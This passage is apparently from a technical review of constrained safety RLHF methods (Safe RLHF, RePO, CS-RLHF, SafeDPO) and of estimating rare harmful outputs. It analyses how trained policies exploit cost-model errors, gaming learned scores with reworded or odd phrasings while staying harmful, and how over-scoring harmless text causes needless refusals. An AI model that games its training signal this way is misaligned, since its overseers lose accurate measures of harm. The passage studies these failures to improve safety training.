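| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B looked about as safe as Qwen2.5-7B when each model answered once, but less safe after 10,000 answers. Ranking models by one answer per prompt can therefore miss differences in how often they fail.

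Sampling this heavily makes the judge's errors matter more. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one. The actual judge flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate on refusals is probably much lower than one in 10,000, but some of the rarest cases it flagged could still be mistakes.

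To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues also built an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations. They sampled from that version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If the unsafe version gives an answer once in a thousand tries and the original once in a hundred million, the weight is 0.00001. This method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their estimates for some requests are far smaller, and they could not check those against direct sampling.

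The benchmark covers harmful requests in general, including requests for deceptive emails and for ways to make someone feel inferior, and the judge's score does not compare how much damage different harmful answers could do. The results support the claim that safety training leaves harmful answers rare but possible, but they do not measure how much of the remaining probability belongs to catastrophic answers.

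Jones and colleagues studied outputs closer to severe harm. They generated 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions for each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the untuned versions of both. They used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest in a much larger sample. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

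The experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, or of a revealing word within it, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. A model can give such a word without giving usable instructions. The models date from 2024, so the probabilities are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting finding is that the highest risk grows predictably with the number of queries.

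Both studies' results depend on the prompts used. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that most pre-release tests cover too few situations, do not represent real use and are recognisable to the model as tests. They estimate how often undesired behaviour occurs in conversations like those in deployment. Such conversations are a better choice of prompts than a hand-picked training mix, but direct estimates become imprecise when the behaviour is very rare.

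Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, treat the probability of a rare behaviour as a property of the model and a stated distribution of prompts together. They search that distribution in stages, each restricted to more severe cases than the last. Across ten open-weight models, the estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the method needed as few as 200 queries. However, they measured only extremely long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power. A similar study of dangerous answers would need a score for severity.

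## How errors in the cost model interact with the constraint

The constraint limits the cost model's scores, and those scores can be wrong. Let H(x, y) be the cost that a response deserves, on the same scale as C, and let the cost-model error ε(x, y) = H(x, y) − C(x, y) be the harm that the score leaves out. The error is positive when the cost model scores a response too low and negative when it scores one too high. For any policy,

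average of H = average of C + average of ε

where all three averages are over the policy's own responses. If the average score is −3 and the average error is 2, the average true cost is −1.

Training measures only the average score, and λ responds to that average, so a growing error does not raise λ. A cost model whose errors average 0 on the reference model's responses can have a large average error on the trained policy's responses, because training changes how often the policy gives each response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) makes the same point about reward models. A reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons it learned from, but optimisation can still concentrate on responses where its error is large and favourable.

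Replacing C with H − ε in the exponential formula shows how strong this effect is:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( (R − λ · H)/β ) · exp( λ · ε/β ) / Z(x)

With an accurate cost model, the second exponential would equal 1. At λ = 1 and β = 1, one point of missed harm makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to an accurately scored alternative. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that factor to 22,000. A higher λ strengthens both the penalty on harm the cost model detects and the bonus for harm it misses.

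The formula also implies that a small increase in λ changes the average of any quantity, across the responses to one prompt, in proportion to the negative of its covariance with the score. The average true cost therefore falls only if, among the responses the policy currently gives, those with higher scores tend to be more harmful. The cost model's accuracy on other responses doesn't affect whether it falls.

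### Constant bias and random noise

Suppose the cost model scores every response 2 points too low. A threshold of −3 then holds the average true cost at −1. The ranking of responses is still right, so the developer can correct the error by setting the threshold at −5. A sample of human labels is enough to find the bias, because the developer can compare the share of responses labeled unsafe with the share that the scores predict.

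A bias that differs between prompts is harder to find but nearly as mild. If the cost model scores every answer to a chemistry question 3 points too low, the best policy for a given λ does not change on that question, because the error is the same for every answer. The bias does lower the average estimated cost across all prompts, which lowers λ.

Random noise does more damage, because training can favor responses whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose that, across the reference model's responses to a prompt, true cost and noise are independent of each other and of the reward, and both are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Under the exponential formula, half of any fall in the average score comes from lower true cost and half from noise. If the reference model averages 0 and the trained policy just meets a threshold of −12, its average true cost is −6. If the noise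 had half the standard deviation of the true cost, four fifths of the fall would come from lower true cost.

### Harmless text with a high score

Safe RLHF's cost model can score a safe reply as unsafe. In one example, a user writing a novel asks how a character could realistically pick a basic lock. The reply says that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith or waiting. Pandit and colleagues label the reply safe, but the cost model gives it 0.80. Read as log-odds, that is a 69% chance that an annotator would call it unsafe. The model also gives 0.70 to a refusal to help someone extract information from government databases, apparently because the refusal contains words such as "dangerous" and "unethical".

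When the cost model scores harmless answers as harmful, the average score rises, and λ rises in response. Suppose 40% of training prompts ask harmless questions on sensitive subjects, every useful answer to them scores 0.8, and every other answer scores −5. The average is about −2.7. With a threshold of −3, the policy violates the constraint without giving any harmful answers, and λ rises until the policy changes. If refusals score −5, the policy has to refuse about 14% of the sensitive questions to bring the average back to −3. It could also learn to give the same answers without the words that raise their scores.

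λ is the same for every prompt, so the extra caution spreads to questions that the cost model scores correctly. Over-scoring therefore tends to make a policy safer than the threshold requires and less helpful than it could be. A developer can notice this, since users complain about refusals.

### Harmful text with a low score

The two-answer example shows the opposite mistake. The safe answer A has a cost of −5, and the more helpful but harmful answer B has a true cost of 10. With β = 1 and λ = 0, B's share is 28.8%.

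If the cost model scores B at −5, both answers have the same score, so the term λ · C cancels and B's share stays at 28.8% for every λ. The average score is −5, which meets a threshold of −3, but the true average cost is −0.69, which exceeds it.

If the cost model scores B at −8, raising λ increases B's share, which is 42% at λ = 0.2, 64% at λ = 0.5 and 89% at λ = 1. The average score improves from −5.9 to −7.7, while the true average cost rises from −0.69 to 8.35.

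| Score given to B | λ needed to keep B at its original 0.1% | B's share at λ = 1 | True average cost at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.4 | 1 in 8 million | −5.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1 in 55,000 | −5.0 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.3% | −4.96 |
| −4 | 6 | 12.9% | −3.06 |
| −5 | none | 28.8% | −0.69 |
| −8 | none | 89.0% | 8.35 |

An error of 5 or even 10 points in a harmful response's cost score matters little as long as λ is high enough. The constraint fails when the cost model scores the harmful response at or below the safe alternative.

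This prompt alone would never raise λ, because its average score is already low, but other prompts that share the same λ can. A developer who adds red-team prompts raises λ for every prompt, including those where the cost model ranks A and B in the wrong order.

Under-scoring some harm also weakens the penalty on harm that the cost model scores correctly. Suppose half the prompts are like the original example, with B correctly scored at 10, and on the other half the cost model mistakenly scores B at −5. The threshold is still −3. On its own, the first half would need λ = 0.064, which holds B's share at 13%. But the other half has an average score of −5, so the first half can average −1 and the constraint is still met. λ drops to 0.007, and B's share on the correctly scored prompts doubles to 27%. The true average cost over all prompts is −0.84, well above the limit.

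A cost model may be most likely to score the worst answers too low. Ji and colleagues' moderation classifier, trained on the same data collection as their cost model, missed severe cases more often than moderate ones.

### Safe answers with ever lower scores

A policy can also lower its average score by making safe answers look safer. While λ is above 0, moving a refusal from −5 to −12 improves the training objective by 7λ, even if the new wording is no safer. Each such gain makes room for unsafe answers elsewhere. If unsafe answers score 10 and the threshold is −3, the room grows as follows:

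| Score of safe answers | Unsafe share the threshold allows | True average cost if safe answers really deserve −5 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 13% | −3.0 |
| −8 | 28% | −0.8 |
| −12 | 41% | 1.1 |
| −20 | 57% | 3.5 |

The cost model's accuracy on safety labels would be 100% in all four rows, yet the constraint gets looser from each row to the next.

Peng and colleagues found scores this low among their Alpaca policy's safe answers. The squared-score penalty in Safe RLHF's later rounds discourages extreme scores on the training data, but it can't control how the network scores text unlike anything in that data.

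### Measured accuracy

Dai and colleagues tested each round's cost model on held-out preference data. They also trained a unified model on balanced data from all three rounds and used it only to evaluate policies.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the more harmful of two responses | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Puts a response on the right side of 0 | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

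The ranking figures may be close to the best possible, although they look poor. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety 66.53% of the time. If all comparisons were equally hard, a judge who always picked the majority's choice would match a single annotator about 79% of the time. Some of the quarter that the cost model ranks wrongly is therefore disagreement among people, which no cost model could predict.

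The safety figures dropped by 11 points in the second round, when the researchers added red-team prompts and collected responses from a policy that had already trained against a cost model, so obvious cases were rarer. An accuracy of about 86% is also less reassuring for a safe policy than for an unsafe one. Crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful. If a cost model misclassified 14% of both the safe and the unsafe responses in such a set, only about 13% of the responses it flagged would be harmful, and the average score would depend more on the cost model's errors than on the policy's harmful responses.

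None of these figures separates over-scoring from under-scoring, which have opposite effects on λ. They also describe responses collected before the policy trained against that round's cost model, so they provide little information about its errors on the responses that training later favours.

Pandit and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.8% for Safe RLHF's cost model, while Dai and colleagues reported 85.83%, a gap too large to be chance. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's sensitivity to keywords. That would explain why it flags refusals, which often repeat the alarming words.

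Another explanation is that the cost model's zero point is shifted. A cost model that adds 5 points to every score would flag nearly all safe responses and miss no unsafe ones, but still rank responses correctly. A difference in how the two groups formatted the text or loaded the model could cause this shift. The results on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones, fit either explanation. When scoring Safe RLHF's answers, its cost model accepted 18 responses to the harmless prompts, while people accepted 221. It also accepted only 14 refusals of the harmful prompts, while people accepted 179. Fixing keyword errors would require better training data, while fixing a shifted zero would require only a new threshold. Ranking accuracy on the same examples would distinguish the two explanations, but Pandit and colleagues don't report it.

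### The case against ranking

Pandit and colleagues also blame the loss. They argue that comparisons overwhelm the safety labels, but this holds only if each label counts once, as explained in the section on the harm score. Their counterexample shows how much the result depends on that condition.

Pandit and colleagues use an example with two safe responses. The first is very safe and has a score fixed at −0.9, and the second is slightly more harmful. Five responses give ten comparisons and five labels, and the example treats all ten comparisons as pushing the second response's score up and all five labels as pushing it down. The best score for the second response is then about 0.1, which is on the unsafe side of zero even though the response is safe.

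In Safe RLHF's loss, each of those ten comparisons brings its own label term for the second response, so the upward and downward pushes have equal weight. The best score C₂ satisfies

σ(C₂) = σ(−0.9 − C₂)

which gives C₂ = −0.45, so the response stays safe.

In a second example in the same paper, Pandit and colleagues claim that the loss heavily penalises a cost model for scoring a safe answer −0.92 and an unsafe one 2.61, which is the correct order. They calculate a loss of 12.2, but they put the safe answer in the position that Safe RLHF reserves for the more harmful one. With the answers in the right positions, the ranking term is 0.03, the label terms are 0.34 and 0.07, and the loss is 0.44.

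The arithmetic doesn't show which kind of cost model works better. The alternative is a classifier built on Llama-2-7B-chat, with only the last six layers and a new output layer trained. A human expert wrote and labelled about 2,280 of the 3,680 examples in its dataset, including many harmless answers with sensitive words. Another 550 came from Safe RLHF's data, and the rest came from language models or imitated known attacks.

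On 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF policy, the classifier marked 786 as safe, and a human expert agreed with 714 of those judgements. Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 as safe, so it flagged as unsafe at least 620 responses that the expert judged safe. This is strong evidence that the classifier over-scores harmless responses much less than the cost model does.

The classifier, however, under-scores more unsafe responses than Safe RLHF's cost model does. It accepted 786 responses, 72 of them unsafe, while the cost model accepted 94, 8 of them unsafe. Of 1,000 responses from Pandit and colleagues' own policy, which was trained against the classifier, the classifier accepted 898, 56 of them unsafe, and the cost model accepted 230, 13 of them unsafe. The unsafe share of accepted responses is similar for both, at 6% to 9%, but the classifier accepts many more responses. Its constraint didn't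 count the harm in the 56 unsafe responses it accepted from this policy.

Pandit and colleagues also trained policies with each cost model, leaving Safe RLHF's Lagrangian method unchanged. Human evaluators judged 64.0% of responses safe when the policy was trained with Safe RLHF's cost model and 75.3% when it was trained with the classifier. The prompts came from a collection that the group designed around the failures the classifier was meant to fix, so the gain might be smaller on other prompts.

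Dai and colleagues had found the reverse when they replaced their cost model with a safety classifier. The two classifiers differ in their training data, starting language model and output (Dai and colleagues used the raw score, while Pandit and colleagues used a probability). The choice of training examples may matter more than whether the loss includes rankings.

### A policy judged by its own cost model

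Many experiments score the trained policy with the same cost model it was trained against. By the identity at the start of this section, such a test measures the average of C but not the average of ε. It can show that the optimiser worked, but not that harm fell by as much as the score did. The result also looks better the more the policy has exploited the cost model's mistakes.

Peng and colleagues used Safe RLHF's first-round cost model for the training signal and GPT-4o as a second judge. GPT-4o rated far fewer responses as safe, but it mostly judged responses to different prompts, so the raw gap reflects differences in both judges and prompts.

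The starting models provide a rough correction, because neither had been trained against the cost model. For each policy, the table gives the odds of a safe response according to the cost model, divided by the odds according to GPT-4o.

| Policy | Trained against this cost model? | Ratio for Alpaca-7B | Ratio for Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| SACPO | No | 2.9 | 3.5 |
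| Safe RLHF | Yes | 9.2 | 3.9 |
| RePO | Yes | 9.5 | 4.9 |

The ratio of 2.5 for both starting models suggests that the cost model had easier prompts, was more lenient, or both. On Alpaca-7B, SACPO hardly changed the ratio, while the two methods that trained against the cost model raised it nearly fourfold, as would be expected if their policies had learned to get better scores from the cost model without becoming safer by GPT-4o's ratings. On Llama3.2-3B the difference is much smaller. The policies may also have become safer mainly on prompts like those in training, which would raise the ratio even if they had not exploited the cost model. Scoring the same answers with both judges would rule out differences in prompts as an explanation.

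Safe RLHF provides better evidence on this point. Its crowdworkers, who never saw the cost model's scores, found far fewer harmful responses after training, so the policy became much safer by the annotators' standard even if it also gained from the cost model's errors.

Averaging over more prompts does not correct bias in the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues train HC-RLHF under a deliberately pessimistic version of the constraint, and their later test allows for the chance that the sampled prompts were unusually favorable. Both steps use the learned cost model, so the safety margin would offset a small bias in that model only by chance.

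### Over-optimisation

Researchers have studied the exploitation of learned scores mostly in reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model, which labelled the training data for a proxy reward model. This let them check a policy's gold score at any point during training against the proxy without paying raters. Too much optimisation against the proxy lowered the gold score. This is the pattern the identity predicts, in which the measured term keeps improving but the error grows faster.

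A constraint can slow this process. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two automatic scores as rewards. One measured how much the model's reply overlapped with a human reply, and the other whether the two had the same intent. They used an average of other text-quality metrics as a proxy for true quality.

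"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" trained a policy on each of two scores alone and recorded the score at which true quality began to fall, called the proxy point. It then trained policies to stay as close as possible to the original model while each score reached its proxy point, with a Lagrange multiplier for each score. Holding the scores exactly at their proxy points worked slightly better than also allowing them to go higher, and both methods beat ordinary PPO. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The two scores also affected each other, and the best pair of thresholds differed from the points found one score at a time.

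*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the same constrained method as a baseline, with a learned reward model and a gold model for evaluation.

Safe RLHF's constraint already has some of this effect, because λ falls once the policy meets the threshold. This is a reason to avoid a very strict threshold. A limit of −12 might be far past the point where lower scores stop corresponding to safer answers, and the constraint would then force the policy to exploit the cost model's errors. Moskovitz and colleagues' method could in principle locate that point, but it needs some access to the true objective, which here means people judging harm at many stages of training. The method also would not stop the policy from finding harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, since optimizing for reward pushes the policy toward those answers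 even when λ is 0.

The KL penalty is the other standard safeguard, and its effect depends on how often the errors are extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a learned reward as true value plus error. Extreme values are very rare when the error is light-tailed, as in a bell curve, and more common than any exponential decay would allow when it is heavy-tailed. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with a KL divergence close to 0 and no more true value than the reference model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, the true value of the policy that is optimal under the penalty grows without limit as the penalty is weakened.

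The dangerous outliers in a cost model are extremely low scores. Suppose some odd phrase scores −1,000 and the reference model produces it once in a million responses. A policy that used the phrase in 1% of its responses would lower its average cost by about 10, with a KL divergence of less than 0.1. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty would be less than 0.01 points of reward. The other 99% of responses could have an average cost of +7 and the policy would still meet a threshold of −3.

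Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly followed a bell curve, with one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but this was an inefficient way to raise reward. Using the best of them 1% of the time would raise the average by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.

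These results are mildly reassuring about cost models, which have a similar design, but Kwa and colleagues did not test one. Their positive result also requires error to be independent of true value, which they doubt is the case in practice. A bounded score rules out the problem. The classifier that Pandit and colleagues use can't go below 0, so no phrase can get a negative score that offsets the scores of the policy's other answers.

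### Remedies tried on reward models and on cost models

Several groups have proposed trusting a score less where it is uncertain. Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and combined their scores conservatively, so that a response earns a high reward only if more than one model scores it highly. With PPO, this always reduced over-optimisation and did better than a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also builds uncertainty about the reward into policy training, estimating that uncertainty from ensembles or by prompting a language model.

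Both works concern reward models, and no published experiment appears to have used an ensemble of cost models in a harm constraint. The conservative choice for such an ensemble would be to use the highest score. Suppose three cost models give the harmful answer B scores of 10, −5 and −5. If the constraint uses their average, 0, λ must reach 1.2 to keep B from becoming more common, but if it uses the highest score, λ = 0.4 is enough.

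Using the highest score from an ensemble of cost models increases over-scoring. If each of three models independently flags 10% of harmless answers on sensitive subjects, the highest score flags 27% of them, and the policy refuses more. An ensemble also wouldn't help where all the models miss the same harmful answers, which is likely when they learn from the same crowdworkers' labels.

Researchers have tried simpler remedies on cost models. Safe RLHF collects new labels and trains a new cost model in each round, so annotators see the kinds of answers that the last policy learned to give. Its developers did not run a version without the new labels, so how much this helped is unknown. Pandit and colleagues changed the training examples and dropped the rankings. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* lists HC-RLHF, RAD and SafeDPO (a version that trains by supervised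 learning) as Safe RLHF's successors. These methods change the constraint or the training algorithm, but not how they handle uncertainty in the harm signal.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does not use a learned cost model. Its method estimates how far the policy is from each harmlessness limit by asking people directly whether responses are harmless. It uses a lower confidence bound on that distance, so it treats the policy as closer to a limit when it has less evidence, and a barrier term pushes the policy away from the limit. The paper proves that the policies run during training meet the limits, provided that the starting policy does and the constraints satisfy a technical condition. This prevents the policy from exploiting errors in a cost model, but it can still exploit harms that the human judges miss.

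## Constraints on every response

Dai and colleagues wrote harmlessness as a rule for every response before they settled for a limit on the average. Several later methods go back to that per-response constraint, C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and response. One way to make it trainable is to restate it as an average of a different quantity:

E[ max(C(x, y), 0) ] = 0

The function max(C, 0) equals the cost when a response is unsafe and 0 when it is safe. It is never negative, so its average is 0 exactly when the policy never gives a response with a cost above 0. Peng and colleagues prove this equivalence and build RePO on it. Safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones, because a safe response adds 0 to the average whether its cost is −10 or −0.1.

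Averaging first and taking the maximum afterwards gives a much weaker condition. In the table, each policy gives its four responses equally often.

| Policy | Costs | Average cost | max(average cost, 0) | Average of max(cost, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | −1, −1, −1, 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| R | −12, −12, −12, 20 | −4 | 0 | 5 |

A penalty on max(average cost, 0) ranks R no worse than P and better than Q, although R gives the most harmful response. A penalty on the average of max(cost, 0) ranks R worst.

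Even when a policy only nearly satisfies the per-response constraint, its share of high-cost responses is bounded much more tightly than under an average constraint. If the average of max(C, 0) is 0.1, at most 0.1/20, or 0.5%, of responses can have a cost of 20. An average cost of −3 could allow 28%, and that figure assumed a lowest possible score, which the 0.5% bound doesn't need.

### How RePO trains

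RePO keeps most of Safe RLHF's training loop. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers. The algorithm then sorts the batch into safe answers, with costs of 0 or less, and unsafe ones. With L_R and L_C for PPO's reward and cost terms, each answer contributes

safe: L_R

unsafe: (L_R − λ · L_C) / (1 + λ)

For safe answers, then, only helpfulness counts. The weight λ follows its own rule:

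λ_new = min( λ + α · (batch average of max(C, 0)), λ_max )

Suppose 40 of 128 answers are unsafe, and those 40 have an average cost of 8. The batch average of max(C, 0) is 2.5, so at α = 0.1, λ rises by 0.25. λ never falls, because the batch average is never negative.

Peng and colleagues sort the answers because they can't apply the maximum to PPO's cost term directly. That term measures how an answer compares with what the policy usually does, so a negative value doesn't mean that the answer is safe. As a side effect of sorting, the cost term can make an unsafe answer more likely but not a safe one, whose objective contains only reward. For example, if the policy's answers to a prompt usually cost 8, an unsafe answer that costs 5 is better than usual, so the cost term makes it more likely. RePO should therefore work best on prompts that the policy already answers safely most of the time,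 where an unsafe answer costs more than usual.

### Why λ has no right value

The duality result behind the finite λ in Safe RLHF usually requires Slater's condition, that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. Peng and colleagues say strict constraints may well violate this condition. The constraint E[max(C, 0)] = 0 always violates it, because the average of a non-negative quantity cannot be below 0.

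In the two-answer example from earlier sections, the safe answer A has a reward of 0 and a cost of −5, the harmful answer B has a reward of 6 and a cost of 10, and β = 1. With the rectified cost, B's probability is 0.1% at λ = 0.6, about 1 in 55,000 at λ = 1 and 1 in 1.2 billion at λ = 2. It approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches 0 at any finite λ. This is why RePO lets λ rise but not fall, and why Peng and colleagues call it a penalty and not a Lagrange multiplier.

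They also cap λ, at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B, to keep it from growing too large. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO is a fixed penalty and is no longer equivalent to the per-response constraint. The unsafe answers that still gain probability are mostly those with costs just above 0. At λ = 15, an unsafe answer with 6 more points of reward than the safe one gains probability if its cost is below 0.4. If B's cost were 0.1, its share would rise from 0.1% to about 8%. RePO's runs also multiplied the reward term by 0.1 or 0.05, which shrinks this range of costs but doesn't eliminate it.

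### RePO's results

Peng and colleagues used the tests described in the section on rare severe outputs. They also instructed GPT-4o to compare each trained policy with its starting model, putting harmlessness first.

| Policy | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe share, cost model | Safe share, GPT-4o | GPT-4o prefers trained policy / starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | 67.64% / 7.95% |
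| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | 63.17% / 18.22% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | 65.31% / 9.50% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | 40.70% / 30.81% |

RePO beat Safe RLHF on all of these measures, including reward, which fell slightly with Safe RLHF. The share of RePO's responses that GPT-4o rated safe was more than 20 points higher than Safe RLHF's on both models. The GPT-4o result matters more than the cost model's, because RePO trained against the cost model.

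The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't quite isolate the effect of the max operation, though Peng and colleagues treat it as if it did. On Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF policy was the one Dai and colleagues had released, from a separate training run. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and scaled the reward term down to a twentieth, and the published Safe RLHF settings don't include this scaling. Some of the gain in safety could come from the extra weight on cost.

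The constraint was also far from satisfied. The cost model scored 4% of the Alpaca policy's answers and 9% of the Llama policy's as unsafe, while GPT-4o classified 28% and 31% as unsafe.

### A fixed penalty on the average

Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF) takes the maximum after the average. Pandit and colleagues drop the multiplier's updates and train the policy on

maximise over π: J_R − λ · max(J_C, 0)

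where J_R is the average reward, J_C is the average cost minus the threshold, and λ stays fixed. They add the usual KL penalty. While the average cost is above the threshold, the penalty pushes every cost down, including those of answers that are already safe. Below the threshold it vanishes, and training pursues helpfulness alone.

Raising λ doesn't turn the average constraint into a constraint on each response. In the two-answer example with a threshold of −3, the best Lagrange multiplier was about 0.064, and any larger fixed λ gives the same policy as an average constraint.

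| λ | B's probability, penalty on max(average cost, 0) | B's probability, penalty on the average of max(cost, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 1 in 55,000 |
| 2 | 13.3% | 1 in 1.2 billion |

The theorem behind CS-RLHF also concerns average cost. If no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the best policy under the penalty has at least as much reward as the best policy under the constraint, and its average cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε. With R_max = 10 and λ = 1,000, the excess would be at most 0.01.

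In the proof, an excess larger than ε would make the penalty larger than R_max and the objective negative. A policy that meets the limit has no penalty, so its objective would be higher, at least 0. This last step assumes that the policy's average reward isn't negative, which the theorem doesn't require. When rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, the average rewards of two policies can differ by up to 2 · R_max, so the safe condition is λ ≥ 2 · R_max/ε. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty.

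Pandit and colleagues choose λ by trying several values and keeping a moderate one, without using R_max. In one test, letting λ vary between 3 and 10 left many answers to jailbreak prompts (requests designed to get around a model's safeguards) on the unsafe side. Fixing it at 30 moved every answer to the safe side, as scored by their own classifier, but many answers lost much of their reward. If rewards ran from −10 to 10, λ = 30 would guarantee only that the excess is at most 0.67 on a cost scale from 0 to 1.

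The loss of helpfulness at λ = 30 is odd, since in theory raising λ further shouldn't change the best policy once λ is large enough. Noise in the average cost may explain the loss. If training estimates this average from one batch at a time, some batches will exceed the threshold by chance, and a large λ penalizes each of them heavily. With one response per batch, max(average cost, 0) equals max(cost, 0), so small batches would make CS-RLHF behave partly like RePO.

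### Is enforcement on every response brittle?

Pandit and colleagues considered a per-response constraint but rejected it, arguing that it would require a worst-case condition over the whole space of responses, "leading to brittle max-violation optimization". This is a fair objection to penalizing only the worst response, because finding that response is infeasible and each update would depend on one extreme score that may be wrong.

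RePO's penalty avoids this problem because it averages the violations of all the unsafe responses in a batch instead of searching for a worst case. But it is brittle in a different way, when the cost model scores a safe response as unsafe. Suppose the cost model gives a score of 0.5 to the only useful answer to a harmless question. Lower scores elsewhere can offset this error under an average constraint, but the per-response constraint counts it as a violation every time, and λ keeps rising until the policy stops giving that answer or λ reaches its cap. As the previous section explained, Safe RLHF's cost model may make this kind of mistake often.

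Pandit and colleagues score each response separately at inference. Their policy writes ten answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest R − λ · max(C − τ, 0). They justify penalizing each response instead of the average cost by noting that the average of max(C − τ, 0) is never smaller than max(E[C] − τ, 0), which makes the per-response penalty more cautious. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the returned answers safe and 73 both safe and helpful. The same selection applied to a Safe RLHF policy gave 49 and 44, though the two policies differed before any selection took place. Sampling more answers isn't always better, since their bound on the damage from errors in the scores grows with the number of candidates.

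### Costs between 0 and 1

CS-RLHF's classifier scores every response between 0 and 1, and this bound does more than the penalty to stop safe responses from compensating for harmful ones. If the average score is 0.05, at most 5% of responses can score 1 and at most 10% can score 0.5 or more, so a limit on the average also limits the rate of flagged outputs.

The rate still depends on the mix of prompts, and it doesn't account for severity. Pandit and colleagues list the lack of severity levels among their method's limitations and suggest graded labels as future work.

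In a test of the two changes together and apart, human evaluators judged the following shares of responses safe:

| Cost model | Updated multiplier | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | 64.0% | 70.3% |
| Classifier | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The share of responses judged both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% with neither the classifier nor the fixed penalty to 90.3% with both. The fixed penalty added 6 points with Safe RLHF's cost model and 18 with the classifier. A difference in scale may explain the larger gain with the classifier. Safe RLHF's multiplier, λ, rises in proportion to the excess cost, which can't be more than 1 with the classifier. Starting from λ = 1, with the learning rate from Safe RLHF's third round, λ would grow by at most about 4% per update. Reward scores can differ by several points, so λ could stay too small to outweigh those differences for much of a short run,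 whereas a fixed penalty is large from the start.

People also compared CS-RLHF's answers with those of other methods on 1,172 prompts. Counting a tie as half a win, CS-RLHF won about 54% of comparisons with Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness. Against SACPO, it won 60% on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness. These margins are modest compared with the gap between 64.0% and 93.6%. The prompts came from the group's own test set, which it built partly around jailbreaks and sensitive keywords.

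### SafeDPO: the rule without a cost model

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from the same per-response constraint but use neither a cost model nor a multiplier. They treat an unsafe response as having a reward of minus infinity. The exponential formula then gives the best policy directly:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x) if y is safe, and 0 if y is unsafe

In the two-answer example, the policy always gives answer A. The result assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model assigns safe responses a total probability of at least some minimum δ. A model that sometimes refuses satisfies this assumption.

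A finite penalty comes close. Suppose each unsafe response loses a fixed amount K of reward, however harmful it is. To keep the total probability of unsafe responses at or below ε on every prompt, it is enough that

K ≥ (r_max − r_min) + β · ln((1 − δ)/δ) + β · ln((1 − ε)/ε)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With a reward range of 10, β = 1, δ = 0.01 and ε = one in a million, K must be about 28. Making unsafe responses a thousand times rarer adds only about 7. The cheapness is appealing, but the formula describes the ideal policy, and a trained network can fall well short of it.

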